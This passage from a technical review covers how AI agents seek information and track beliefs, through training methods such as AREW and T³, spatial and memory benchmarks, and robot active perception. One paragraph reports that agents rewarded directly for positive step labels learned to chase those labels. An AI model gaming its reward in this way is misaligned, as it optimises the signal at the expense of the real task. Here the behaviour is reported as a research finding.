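| Medical questioning | Number of new clinical facts the reply contains | Change in the right answer's lead over the best wrong one |

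The first question score works because the weights cannot be negative. If one film is better on every chosen attribute, the user will prefer it whatever the weights are, so the user's reply gives no information about the weights.

As training went on, rewards rose on both tasks. Belief tracking improved only slightly, and the question scores leveled off or fell.

To find out why, Zou and colleagues kept the questions and replies fixed and changed only the belief tracker, which was the agent itself, a hand-written rule, or a stronger language model. More informative questions correlated only weakly with higher rewards when the agent updated its own belief, but much more strongly when either of the better trackers did. Since nothing else changed, the difference must come from the updates. If the agent misreads or ignores the reply to a good question, the question leads to little reward, and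 training does little to reinforce it.

Unlike the experiments on Dreamer agents, this experiment intervenes on belief tracking. It shows that a poor tracker weakens the incentive to ask good questions. The researchers did not then train the agent with the improved tracker, so the experiment does not establish whether a better tracker leads to better questions.

Another test replaced every patient's reply with "Unknown". Before reinforcement learning, this lowered the agent's accuracy from 41.25% to 30.50%. After reinforcement learning, accuracy fell only from 61.00% to 55.50%. Guessing among four answers would score 25% on average, so the untrained agent lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, while the trained agent lost about 15% of its own. A measure of how consistently the agent kept to its initial judgment rose from 78.7 to 92.8. Training had apparently taught the agent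 to answer from the case description and rely less on the patient's replies.

That could be reasonable to learn, since an agent that gets more out of the case description has less to gain from asking, and sticking to a first judgment is a fault only if the replies warrant a change. But agents later trained to ask better questions scored higher than ordinarily trained ones, so the replies still held useful information. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The paper's main results give 50.50% for ordinary reinforcement learning on this task, so the 61.00% evidently comes from a different run or setting.

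### Why the two weaknesses persist

The theory behind self-locking uses two quantities. The first, $I$, measures the questions. It is how much a perfect Bayesian reasoner's probability for the true answer would rise over a conversation if the agent's policy chose the questions. The second, $C$, measures belief tracking. It adds up all the increases in the agent's own probability for the true answer, ignoring the decreases. For an agent that starts low on both, Zou and colleagues prove that one training step can improve them by at most about

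$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\,C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_1 I + \beta_2 C)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are constants that depend on the problem. If the agent learns almost nothing from replies, $C$ is near zero and training can barely improve its questions. If the questions are also poor, training can barely improve its tracking. The minimum number of steps needed to escape grows with the logarithm of how far below the threshold the agent starts, so each halving of its starting level adds about the same number of steps.

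These upper limits on improvement allow the agent to escape self-locking eventually, and they do not imply that its questions get worse. They also assume that no question the agent asks produces much more progress than $C$, its average over whole conversations. Suppose an agent asks a decisive question in one conversation out of a hundred, raising its probability for the true answer by 0.5, and learns nothing otherwise. Then $C$ is 0.005, a hundredth of what that question achieves, and the constant $\alpha$ has to be so large that the limit barely constrains improvement. Self-locking is therefore most plausible when progress requires many questions that each contribute a little.

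A Dreamer agent whose memory loses what the sign in the maze says could get stuck in a similar way. But Dreamer's RSSM learns to track the hidden state mainly by predicting observations, so it can learn what a sign means from accidental readings that earned no reward. That should make it easier for the agent to get unstuck, unless the sign is so small that it barely affects the training loss. Believer avoided a similar problem in Sphinx by first learning its belief from random play.

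### Giving credit to single questions

The proposed remedy, AREW, gives the training algorithm labels that mark which steps were useful. It labels a question +1 if the reply contains something new and −1 otherwise. It labels belief updates similarly, in most tasks by whether they move toward the true answer, which must be available during training.

Reinforcement learning makes a step more or less likely according to its advantage $A_t$, an estimate of how much better than expected things went after it. AREW adds $\lambda u_t$ to the advantage, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment and

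$$u_t = \begin{cases} +1/P & \text{for a step labeled } +1 \\ -1/N & \text{for a step labeled } -1 \end{cases}$$

with $P$ and $N$ the numbers of steps with each label in that conversation. If two questions were useful and eight were not, each useful one gets $+\lambda/2$ and each useless one $-\lambda/8$. The adjustments always add up to zero, so an agent cannot increase the total by collecting more positive labels. The reward for the task stays the same.

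The table gives average test scores for Qwen2.5-7B. In the troubleshooting task, the agent asks a customer yes/no questions to find a fault.

| Task | Untrained | Ordinary training | AREW, questions only | AREW, questions and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes | 15.0 | 24.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| Preferences, three attributes | 10.0 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Medical questioning | 39.0 | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
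| Troubleshooting, easy | 24.3 | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 13.3 | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

On the preference task with three attributes, the average question score was 0.05 after ordinary training and 0.83 after AREW. When GPT-5 graded the questions instead, the scores were 0.18 and 0.67.

AREW directly encourages informative questions, so this increase isn't evidence that better beliefs lead to better questions. A more relevant version labeled only the belief updates. It also earned higher rewards than ordinary training, but the researchers didn't compare the questions.

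Some of AREW's gains may be partly luck, because scores on the task with three attributes may vary by ten or twenty points between training runs. Zou and colleagues flipped a random share of the labels to test how AREW copes with errors. The score on this task fell from 80.3 to 40.0 with 10% of labels flipped, then rose to 65.0 with 20%. With half flipped, the labels carry no information and in theory should give no benefit, but the agent still scored 30.3, compared with 18.3 for ordinary training. The evidence for an overall advantage is more convincing, since AREW beat ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons across tasks and two language models.

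The way AREW uses the labels also seems to matter. With 20% of labels flipped, rewarding the agent directly for each positive label scored 32.3, compared with 65.0 for AREW. With 30% of the negative labels changed to positive, the directly rewarded agent learned to seek positive labels, ending up with about six positively labeled tokens for every negative one, compared with 1.6 under AREW.

In a simulation of telecom support, either the agent or the customer can run diagnostics and make repairs. Under ordinary training, the agent increasingly told the customer what to do and used its own tools less. This solved some tasks, but the agent did poorly on those that required its own tools. After 70 training steps, its average reward was 0.20, compared with 0.50 under AREW.

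Most of this evidence comes from models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Without any of this training, OpenAI's larger o4-mini scored 74.7 on medical questioning but only 21.2 on preferences with three attributes, so a stronger model does not solve the problem on every task.

### Belief traps and the credit for early questions

A year earlier, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, had described what happens within a single conversation once the agent's belief goes wrong. They measure how far a belief $b$ is from the truth by

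$$\Psi(b) = -\log b(s^*)$$

where $b(s^*)$ is the probability the agent gives to the true state. $\Psi$ is zero when the agent is certain of the truth and grows as that probability shrinks. The main assumption is that an agent makes larger updating errors when it is already far from the truth. Beyond some value of $\Psi$, these errors outweigh what the agent learns from its questions, and on average it gets no closer to the truth. The paper calls this a belief-trap region. In preference estimation, the measured updating errors of two Qwen models did grow in this way.

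An agent can be in the trap because it is unsure or because it is confident in a wrong answer. Suppose there are a thousand possible answers. An agent that considers them all equally likely gives the true one a probability of 0.001. So does an agent that is 99.9% sure of a wrong answer and gives the remaining 0.1% to the true one. Both have a $\Psi$ of 6.9, but only the unsure agent still has a reason to ask. $\Psi$ therefore predicts when questions stop helping but not whether the agent will stop asking them.

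The trap also affects what the agent later learns from the conversation. Suppose a good early question raises the agent's estimated chance of success from 0.25 to 0.60, but the agent then loses track, asks a long series of useless questions and fails. If training counts everything after the question without discounting, the question's credit is the change from 0.25 to 0, or −0.25, so training makes the good question less likely. If the calculation had stopped before the agent lost track, the credit would have been +0.35.

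In a sense the negative credit is right, because for this agent the good question did not lead to success. But it discourages a skill that would pay off once the agent learned to use the answers. Zou and colleagues give a formal condition under which the average credit for an early question turns negative. With little discounting, it is

$$\kappa\,\rho > \frac{\Delta}{L}$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of turns from the question to the trap, $L$ is the number of turns in the trap, $\rho$ is the average fall per trapped turn in the probability of the true state, and $\kappa$ is the smallest rate at which the estimated chance of success changes with that probability. This condition is too strict to be useful. The total fall $\rho L$ cannot exceed 1, nor can $\kappa$ if the estimates lie between 0 and 1, while $\Delta$ is at least 1. The measurements are better evidence. In failed conversations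 on two tasks, the credit for early steps drifted downward, and cutting off the useless ending reduced the drift.

The remedy, called T³, ends a training conversation once progress seems to have stalled. In a task where the agent must identify a hidden circuit, it stops after three turns in which the agent eliminates no candidates. In a number-guessing game, it stops when a guess contradicts earlier feedback. In preference estimation, it stops when the estimate moves away from the true weights twice in a row, so this rule requires access to those weights.

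Truncation improved nearly every score across five tasks and three training algorithms. The largest gain was 41 points in recommending films, although several were below one point. It also reduced the text generated during training by up to 34%. To check that the timing of the cut mattered, the researchers also ended conversations at random:

| When training ends a conversation early | Circuits | Preference estimation |
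|---|---|---|
| Never | 61.7 | 42.0 |
| When progress stalls | 77.8 | 49.0 |
| At random, 10% chance per step | 69.0 | not tested |
| At random, 20% chance per step | 57.5 | 43.3 |
| At random, 50% chance per step | 13.2 | 44.7 |

On the circuit task, stopping at random with a small probability brought almost half the gain of the proper stopping rule, so part of the benefit comes from shorter conversations, whether or not the agent had lost track. The remaining gain suggests that removing stalled endings also helps. The gains were smaller for a model with three billion parameters, perhaps because it lost track too early to learn much from the part before the cut.

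These scores measure how often the agents found the answer, so they are only indirect evidence of better questions. A Dreamer agent is less exposed to long useless endings because its imagined rollouts are short. The same problem could occur on a smaller scale if the agent looks at a sign during a rollout and the model then loses the information from it.

### Maps that get worse during exploration

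*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests existing models in simulated buildings with three connected rooms and twelve objects. The models received no training for the task, so misplaced credit cannot explain their behavior. At each step an agent can turn, walk to a visible object or observe what is in front of it. It decides when to stop, up to a limit of 20 steps, and then answers questions about the layout. In one version the agent reads descriptions such as "front-left and near", and in the other it sees images.

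After every step, the researchers asked the agent to write out a map with the position and facing direction of each object it had seen. They also asked for a map of only what was in view. Comparing the two maps can show whether an error began when the agent saw an object or arose later. To test whether the agent knew what it had not seen, they showed it an empty floor plan with marked points and asked which points it had not yet observed.

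The table gives results for the two strongest models in the study, both from late 2025. All rows are percentages except the number of steps.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position accuracy, newly seen objects | 86.8 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 68.5 |
| Position estimates no worse than a turn earlier | 67.6 | 67.7 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
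| Position accuracy, final map | 75.1 | 75.5 | 42.0 | 62.5 |
| Recognizing unobserved points | 64.5 | 79.2 | 53.7 | 70.2 |
| Steps before stopping | 11.4 | 13.5 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| Layout questions, after own exploration | 72.0 | 81.5 | 46.0 | 57.3 |
| Layout questions, after scripted exploration | 90.4 | 86.5 | 57.1 | 60.5 |

With image input, GPT-5.2 estimated objects' positions fairly well when it first saw them but often replaced those estimates with worse ones later. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models overwrite correct facts, which is a form of mistracking.

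Two features of the measurements exaggerate this. The final map loses points for objects the agent never saw, so its low accuracy partly reflects incomplete exploration. The stability measure counts any worsening, however small, so slight changes from turn to turn in the coordinates a model wrote down would often count as worsening even if its underlying belief stayed the same. Models did slightly worse on the layout questions when they had to write out a map first, which is some evidence that the written map differs from the underlying belief. Even so, agents with more accurate maps tended to answer more questions correctly (correlations of 0.42 to 0.65), and scores rose to about 95% when the researchers supplied a correct map.

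GPT-5.2 explored differently in the two versions. With text, it gathered information quickly at first, then slowed and often stopped with parts of the building unexplored. It tended to head for each new door before finishing the room it was in. Gemini 3 Pro usually looked all the way around a room before moving on. It was also better at recognizing what it had not seen, explored longer, and answered more questions correctly. This fits the idea that an agent stops too early if it does not know what it has not seen.

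With images, GPT-5.2 was again worse at recognizing unobserved points, but it took more steps than Gemini 3 Pro and still scored lower. A simple scripted explorer covered the building in about nine steps. GPT-5.2 therefore wasted steps in the image version, whereas it had explored too little in the other version. This is only weak evidence that poor knowledge of what remained unseen caused either problem, because the comparison covers just two models that differ in many other ways.

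In a further test, Zhang and colleagues moved or turned four objects after the first exploration and sent the agents back to find the changes. With text, GPT-5.2 found nearly all of them and stopped soon after seeing the last changed object. With images, it took 13.1 steps on average, including 6.2 after all the changed objects had come into view. It also kept the old facing direction for 69% of the objects that had turned, which the researchers call belief inertia.

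Here the agent searched more when it failed to update its belief. It kept looking for changes it had already seen but not recognized. The main fault may be in perception, however. The models were poor at judging from an image which way an object faced, and an agent that cannot interpret new evidence has little basis for changing its estimate.

### Is underconfidence the safer fault?

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into two language models. A belief model keeps a list of claims about the environment, such as where an exit leads, and gives each one of seven labels, from "confirmed" through "possible" to "unknown". A policy model chooses the next action from the goal, this list and the latest observation, without seeing the rest of the history. Reinforcement learning trains both models together.

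The researchers tested the design in text adventure games in which the agent has to find objects or follow a recipe. With a base model of four billion parameters, the agent completed 79.3% of games and took 35.0 steps on average, compared with 74.0% and 29.8 steps for an agent trained to choose actions directly from the history. When the researchers removed the finer degrees of doubt and allowed only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown", success fell to 65.3% and the average rose to 50.1 steps.

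The labels mostly understated how often claims were true. Claims marked "possible" should be true about half the time, but at one stage 84% of them were. Claims marked "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time. Singh and colleagues argue that such underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, because a hesitant agent keeps exploring while an overconfident one may act irreversibly on a false belief. They cite earlier work for this argument and do not test it.

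The measurements overstate the agent's underconfidence because the researchers count "unknown" as a probability of 0, although the agent's instructions define it as having no evidence. In the early steps, 68% of claims with this label were true, so the average squared error on these claims is 0.68 if "unknown" means 0, but 0.25 if it means 0.5. Counting "unknown" as 0 therefore explains some of the agent's poor Brier score, which is the average squared error over all claims. That score fell from 0.40 to 0.28 during an episode, still worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by calling every claim 50% likely.

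Training may also have made the belief model more cautious. A quarter of its reward depends on using the seven labels evenly. If most of its claims are true, it can do that only by giving cautious labels to some claims that should get confident ones.

The caution may not affect exploration, because the policy model can learn to correct for it, as a Dreamer actor might correct for a filter's consistent errors.

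Even when labeling a belief as uncertain changes the agent's behavior, caution is justified only if looking carries little penalty and a wrong act is hard to undo. In the games, the agent is rewarded only for success and had up to 100 steps in the tests, so extra checks don't reduce its reward unless it runs out of steps. When looking is penalized, as in the tiger problem, an underconfident agent may give up without looking at all.

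The price may also fall on others. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), several agents work for one person who can answer only one question at a time. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search old records or ask. The records contain the answer with probability $p$, and if they do, each search finds it with probability $\alpha$. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

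$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

Suppose that $p$ is 0.8, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and a search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 30%. The first search has a 40% chance, the second 33% and the third 25%, so the agent should search twice before asking. An agent that wrongly puts $p$ at 0.4 gives the first search only a 20% chance and asks at once. Two searches would have answered 60% of its questions. Those questions take up the person's time unnecessarily and may delay another agent that can get its answer only by asking.

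This agent is underconfident about its records, so it asks more and searches less. Counting only its questions would overstate how much information it seeks. Wang and colleagues also show that an agent's own uncertainty alone doesn't determine when it should ask. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. In their simulations, a policy that accounted for how the agents' questions delayed one another reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. Their model assumes that the agents know the true probabilities, so the effect of underconfidence described here is an inference from its formula.

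Agent-BRACE would make a direct test fairly easy because its belief is written in words. A researcher could keep every claim the same, shift all the certainty labels one step up or down, and count how often the agent checks something before an irreversible action. Penalizing each step in some games would show how large the penalty must be before the agent whose labels were shifted toward doubt is no longer the safer one.

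## Benchmarks: what memory and active-perception scores reveal

Two kinds of benchmark are relevant to how belief errors affect information-seeking. A memory benchmark gives the agent the evidence, or lets it come across the evidence, and tests whether its belief lasts until the agent needs it. An active-perception benchmark hides the evidence and tests whether the agent seeks it out. An agent can do well on one kind and badly on the other. For example, a robot might remember every sign it has read but never move closer to a sign that is too far away to read.

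Memory and active perception are hard to test separately. An agent that forgets where it has looked will search the same places again, so a memory fault can look like a poor search strategy.

### Memory: does the belief last?

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced Memory Maze, an early test of Dreamer's memory. An agent explores a random maze and earns a reward each time it reaches the colored object that is its current target. The objects don't move, so it helps to remember where they are. Dreamer did well in small mazes but scored lower than people in large ones.

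Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, replaced the recurrent network in DreamerV3's world model with a state-space model, a sequence network that carries information over longer spans. The new agent, Recall to Imagine, outperformed people in Memory Maze. This suggests that memory limited Dreamer more than learning from imagined rollouts did. But the new network also makes it easier to learn which early actions led to later rewards, so better memory may not explain the whole gain.

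A low score on a task indicates poor memory only if a better memory would raise the score. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) call tasks that meet this condition "memory-improvable". To find them, they look for tasks in which agents that receive more of the true state do much better than agents that receive less. Without such a gap, something other than memory is limiting the score.

Newer benchmarks test language models that control simulated robots. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a record of earlier activity in a home, then a task that depends on it. For example, the record may show a book moving from the bed to a box and then to a desk, and the model has to fetch the book. The table gives success rates in percent. EMem is an external memory that replaces an object's old location with its latest one.

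| Model | Object seen in passing | Object moved or changed | Action that failed before | Rule learned from corrections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.0 | 53.9 | 60.5 | 75.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 46.7 | 51.0 | 69.0 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.1 | 25.8 | 19.0 | 41.4 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with EMem | 71.2 | 58.1 | 44.1 | 62.1 | 58.9 |

Liang and colleagues examined 400 of GPT-5.4-mini's failures. Of these, 61.3% began when the model acted on a memory that the record contradicted. Such mistracking can keep an agent from searching further.

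The standard test provides the full history as text but only the latest image. Adding as many earlier images as would fit lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 36.6% to 26.2% on 800 episodes.

Correcting a belief also did not always lead to the right action. On tasks where an action had already failed, EMem cut Qwen3-VL-32B's rate of repeating known mistakes from 24.7% to 3.0%, but its success rate rose only from 45.3% to 47.9%. For instance, the model had learned which drawer was locked but still did not choose a usable one.

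The agents in this benchmark do not choose what goes into the record, so the scores measure how well the agents maintain a belief but not how errors in that belief change their decisions to look for information.

### When a world model remembers its own predictions

*Context Compaction for World Models* (Tirmazi, 2026) tests memory inside the world model. Four small transformers, each with about 14 million parameters, predict what an observer sees while wandering through a grid of 64 rooms. When the observer returns to a room, the model should predict the same room.

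A correct prediction could be a guess based on the last few rooms. Tirmazi therefore repeats each prediction with the latest five steps unchanged and all earlier ones replaced with steps from a different world. The drop in accuracy measures how much the model gained from its longer memory.

The models can read 128 steps at once, and for rooms last seen longer ago than that, this gain was only 0.03 to 0.06. Tirmazi then added a program that condenses the history into a short walk through every visited room, using the latest view of each. The gain rose to 0.39 to 0.51 without retraining. This is an ideal case, because the program has information about how the rooms connect.

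In an imagined rollout, a model's memory holds its own predictions instead of real images. To imitate this, Tirmazi stored the model's prediction instead of the true view each time the observer returned to a room. The two models that can attend to the whole context in every layer kept a gain of 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two, the lower layers can attend only to the latest two steps. Their gain fell from at least 0.37 with true images and the condensed history to 0.09 or less with stored predictions, and it was no more than 0.14 even when the observer returned after only eight steps.

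A memory that works on real images can therefore fail in imagination, where a Dreamer actor learns whether reading a sign increases its reward, and a test on real images would not detect the fault. The experiment identifies this risk for Dreamer but doesn't show that Dreamer has the fault, because Dreamer's recurrent memory differs from both kinds of transformer and Tirmazi's observer moves at random.

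### Active perception: does the agent get the evidence?

Schneider, Duret and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile MNIST*, present a set of touch tasks built on ap_gym, their software for testing active perception. In one task, a simulated robot has to identify a three-dimensional handwritten digit by touch alone. It touches the digit 16 times, choosing where to move the sensor, and gives a prediction after every touch. Its reward at each step is

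$$r_t = r_{\text{base}} - \ell(y^*, y_t)$$

where $y^*$ is the true digit, $y_t$ is the prediction, $\ell$ is the prediction error and $r_{\text{base}}$ can include a penalty on movement. Because every prediction counts, the agent does better if it finds informative places early.

The prediction can be a probability for each digit, so researchers can read this agent's belief directly. If the error is the negative log probability of the true digit, its expected value splits into two parts:

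$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat b(y^*)\big] = H(b) + \mathrm{KL}\big[b\,\|\,\hat b\big]$$

Here $b$ is the belief the touches justify and $\hat b$ is the belief the agent states. The entropy $H(b)$ is the uncertainty that remains after the touches, and the divergence is the loss from misinterpreting them.

Suppose that only 3 and 8 are still possible. One agent has touched uninformative places and correctly gives 3 a probability of 50%. Another has found evidence that makes the probability 90%, but still says 50%. A third has the same evidence as the second and says 99.9%. All three have an expected error of about 0.69, although the first needs to search better, the second is underconfident and the third is overconfident. The lowest possible expected error with the second and third agents' evidence is 0.33. The score alone is not enough to distinguish these agents, and it is difficult to compute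 the belief that the evidence warrants from touch images.

The agent also has to use all 16 touches. Overconfidence can make it touch the wrong places but cannot make it stop too soon.

*APPLE* (Schneider, de Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for learning such tasks without a world model. One transformer takes the history of touches as input and outputs both the prediction and the next movement. Supervised learning improves the predictions, while reinforcement learning rewards movements that lead to better predictions.

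This creates a risk of self-locking, because an informative touch brings little reward while the agent cannot interpret it. APPLE partly counters this by recalculating the rewards of stored touches with the current predictor. A touch that brought little reward early in training can then bring more once the agent has learned to interpret it.

### Robots that have to turn their heads

*ActiveArena* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots look around before they act. A simulated two-armed robot stands in a workspace that spans about 180 degrees, so no single view shows everything. The 35 tasks include finding an object, comparing candidates, and turning over a can to read its production date. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations per task.

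The table gives results in scenes with new backgrounds, new lighting and more clutter, as percentages of all attempts. The failure columns are calculated from Li and colleagues' success rates and breakdown of failures. Fast-WAM is a world-action model, a robot policy that also learns to predict how a scene will change. Neither Fast-WAM nor π0.5 has any memory of earlier views.

| Policy | Succeeded | Never saw all relevant objects | Saw them all, but not in the final view | Had them all in the final view but failed |
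|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1.7 | 24.8 | 43.1 | 30.5 |
| Fast-WAM | 2.1 | 20.2 | 46.2 | 31.5 |
| MemER | 23.4 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 54.0 |
| ActiveArena-OFT | 47.6 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 46.9 |

In familiar scenes, Fast-WAM succeeded 35.6% of the time and ActiveArena-OFT 63.0%. When Li and colleagues removed the controls for changing the viewpoint, success fell below 1% in both settings. Policies with memory also did better on eight real-robot tasks, where ActiveArena-OFT averaged 55.6%, MemER 34.4% and π0.5 23.8%.

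Li and colleagues attribute the failures in the fourth column to memory retrieval and those in the last column to reasoning or control, but neither explanation is certain. A robot may remember an object's position without having the object in its final view, so the object's absence does not prove a memory fault. A can may also be in view with its production date facing away, so the robot still lacks the evidence it needs.

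Changing only the memory had a large effect on searching. In the new scenes, a version of ActiveArena-OFT with no memory succeeded 6.1% of the time, because it could not keep track of where it had looked. A version that stored up to 12 images succeeded 16.0% of the time when it saved an image at each predicted start of a new subtask, and 47.6% when it saved images at regular intervals. Saving at regular intervals did not require the policy to judge correctly what stage it had reached.

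These robots learned by copying demonstrations that already included looking. Their success does not show that they estimated how useful a look would be, because a robot could copy the head turns without representing any uncertainty.

### Digits through a small window

In *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), unlike in the touch task, the agent decides when to stop looking and answer. The agent, a multimodal language model, sees a handwritten digit through a window that covers about a twelfth of the image. It can move the window up to 36 times, or up to 78 times when there are two digits.

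The ten models recognized 83% to 99% of single digits when they saw the whole image. With the window, the best model, Gemini-3.7-Flash, identified 75% of single digits and 47% of pairs. Five models got no pairs right.

Some attempts ended far too soon. In 1,600 attempts at pairs of digits, the models gave a one-digit answer 323 times, and in 238 of these they had not seen any part of the other digit. They had often mistaken the blank space beside the first digit for the end of the sequence, and had used only about 15 of the 78 steps. In other attempts, the model kept a wrong belief. Toh and colleagues examined 39 attempts by Gemini-3.7-Flash and found a wrong digit in its notes in 17. In 15 of those, it kept that digit in its final answer despite later evidence.

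During the original search, the models could see only the current glimpse and had to rely on their own notes. To separate searching from interpretation, Toh and colleagues then combined all of a model's glimpses into one picture, each in its correct place, and asked the model to answer again. The table gives the results for pairs in percent.

| Model | Share of the digits' strokes seen | Correct from notes | Correct from the assembled picture | Correct from the full image |
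|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-5-Fable | 82.0 | 18 | 69 | 89 |
| Claude-5-Opus | 80.5 | 13 | 67 | 91 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 61.0 | 6 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 42.5 | 0 | 6 | 82 |

All four scores from notes are low, but for different reasons. Claude-5-Fable had gathered most of the evidence, and it gained 51 points when that evidence was assembled into a picture for it. GPT-5.6-Sol gained only 6 points because much of the evidence was missing. Its memory could still be poor, because the gain would have been small either way with so little evidence to assemble.

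A replay cannot show how a better memory would have changed the search, so Toh and colleagues also gave five models the assembled picture during the search. The table gives the average number of steps on pairs, with the percentage of correct answers in brackets.

| Model | Own notes | All past glimpses, shown separately | Assembled picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 18.3 (20) | 12.0 (5) | 16.8 (16) |
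| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 39.3 (15) | 15.1 (18) | 17.6 (34) |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 34.8 (6) | 14.7 (22) | 20.4 (38) |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69.7 (0) | 39.7 (1) | 44.6 (1) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22.5 (0) | 17.0 (1) | 14.5 (1) |

Every model took fewer looks when it could see a picture assembled from all its past glimpses than when it relied on its own notes, partly because the notes led to wasted moves. Gemini-3.7-Flash returned to a place it had already seen in 45% of its moves with notes, compared with 6% with the assembled picture.

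However, four of the five models looked more when given the assembled picture than when given separate glimpses. One possible reason is that the picture shows unseen areas in gray, so the model can tell where it hasn't looked. A better record of past observations can therefore reduce looking by preventing repetition or increase it by showing what remains unseen.

This is some of the more direct evidence that the form of an agent's memory changes how much information it gathers. However, it comes from language models, and the experiment changed the form of the input along with the quality of the record. Looking also carried no penalty within the step limit, so the experiment does not show what the models would have given up to look again.

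Gemini-3.7-Flash did better still when it could write and run programs. It wrote its own code to assemble the glimpses, took 41 steps on average and identified 63% of pairs. Toh and colleagues caution that the software's built-in instructions may have encouraged it to work longer. It saw at least three-quarters of each digit in 92 of the 100 attempts, but still misidentified the pair in 32 of those.

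### Extra information during training

A robot may also fail to look because it never learned that looking pays. Researchers can help by supplying privileged information during training, such as the position of a hidden toy, and removing it afterwards. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* does this without a world model. Its policy $\pi$ learns to imitate recorded actions, and the training objective weights each one by how well it worked out:

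$$e^{A(s,z,a)/\tau}\,\log \pi(a\mid z)$$

Here $s$ is the true state, $z$ is the robot's memory and $a$ is the action. The advantage $A$ estimates how much better the action is than the robot's usual behavior, and a smaller $\tau$ gives more weight to good actions. Only the advantage uses the true state, so the policy can act on $z$ without the extra sensors.

The advantage depends on $z$ as well as $s$, which matters because looking behind a box may change only what the robot remembers and move nothing in the room. An estimate based on $s$ alone could give the look no credit, even though the robot will act better afterwards. Including $z$ lets the estimate account for that improvement.

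The method outperformed earlier approaches across eight simulated and real tasks. One comparison tested it against the same algorithm with the privileged information removed from the value estimates. Both deployed policies had the same sensors, so the better result shows that training, rather than sensors, had limited the weaker policy.

In several of the tasks, the robot searches with a camera on its wrist, and then a general-purpose policy takes over to grasp the object. The study scores the search separately, so a failed grasp does not count as a failed search. The search score depends on whether the target comes into view, whether the robot approaches it, and whether the camera stays on it.

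Two Dreamer agents use privileged information in their world models. The Informed Dreamer, by Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, learns to predict the extra information as well as the usual observation, which sped up learning in several environments. Predicting this information could keep the model from discarding a small but decisive sign. Scaffolder (Hu, Springer and colleagues, 2024, *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning*) uses extra sensors to train its critic and to explore, as well as in its world model. On ten robot tasks, it often did about as well as agents that kept the extra sensors.

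### An explicit belief compared with DreamerV3

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called Pinductor. A language model reads a task description and a few recorded episodes, then writes a POMDP program that specifies how episodes start, what actions do, what the agent observes and what rewards it receives. The language model revises the program where its predictions fail. A particle filter uses the program to maintain an explicit belief about the hidden state, and a planner chooses actions based on that belief.

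Pinductor learned from 10 to 50 recorded episodes, depending on the task, and three episodes of its own. DreamerV3 started with the same recordings and then played 1,000 episodes. Pinductor's average return was higher than DreamerV3's on a grid task with lava, where Pinductor scored 0.59 and won 83% of episodes, and on an easy version of Minesweeper, where it scored 0.68. Its return was lower than DreamerV3's on a grid task with a locked door, where it scored 0.36, and on another with the goal in a random corner. On the other tasks, the two systems' average returns were within 0.06 of each other.

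This does not show that an explicit belief is better than Dreamer's implicit one, because Pinductor also had a language model's general knowledge, a written description of the task and a list of the variables that make up the state. That knowledge was not enough by itself, however, since a single unrevised program from the language model won only 8% of the lava episodes.

Some of the controls in this study show clearly where a fault lies. On medium and hard Minesweeper, even the correct program won at most 3% of games with the same filter and planner, so a better learned model could not have helped much. In a block-stacking task, the correct program won 97% of episodes and Pinductor's won 60%. Six and colleagues traced part of the difference to the recordings, which never showed what happens when the gripper pushes against the end of the row. The gripper cannot sense which column it is in.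 Pinductor often inferred the wrong rule for pushing against the end, and its own three episodes did not reliably correct the error.

The planner can also give the agent a bonus for reducing uncertainty. On the grid tasks, the best bonus weight was 1 for Pinductor and 0 for POMDP Coder, a similar agent that learns from the true states after each episode. POMDP Coder's filter keeps only states that match an observation exactly, while Pinductor's gives partial credit to inexact matches and narrows its belief more smoothly. The two agents' learned programs also differed, so the filter may not explain the different weights.

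Pinductor would also suit the missing experiment on confidence. Its filter weights each possible state by

$$w \propto e^{-d/\kappa}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the predicted and actual observation. Halving $\kappa$ squares the ratio between any two weights, which is exactly tempered updating with $\beta = 2$. A researcher could freeze the program and the planner, vary $\kappa$ while the agent acts, and count how often it pays for an observation. The test would need more than the ten particles used on the grid tasks, because so few can lose the true state by chance.

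### Finding the fault behind a low score

A fault unrelated to belief can look like a failure of active perception. Li and colleagues replaced only the part of ActiveArena-OFT that produces motor commands, keeping the same images, memory and training data, and success in familiar scenes fell from 63.0% to 22.3%.

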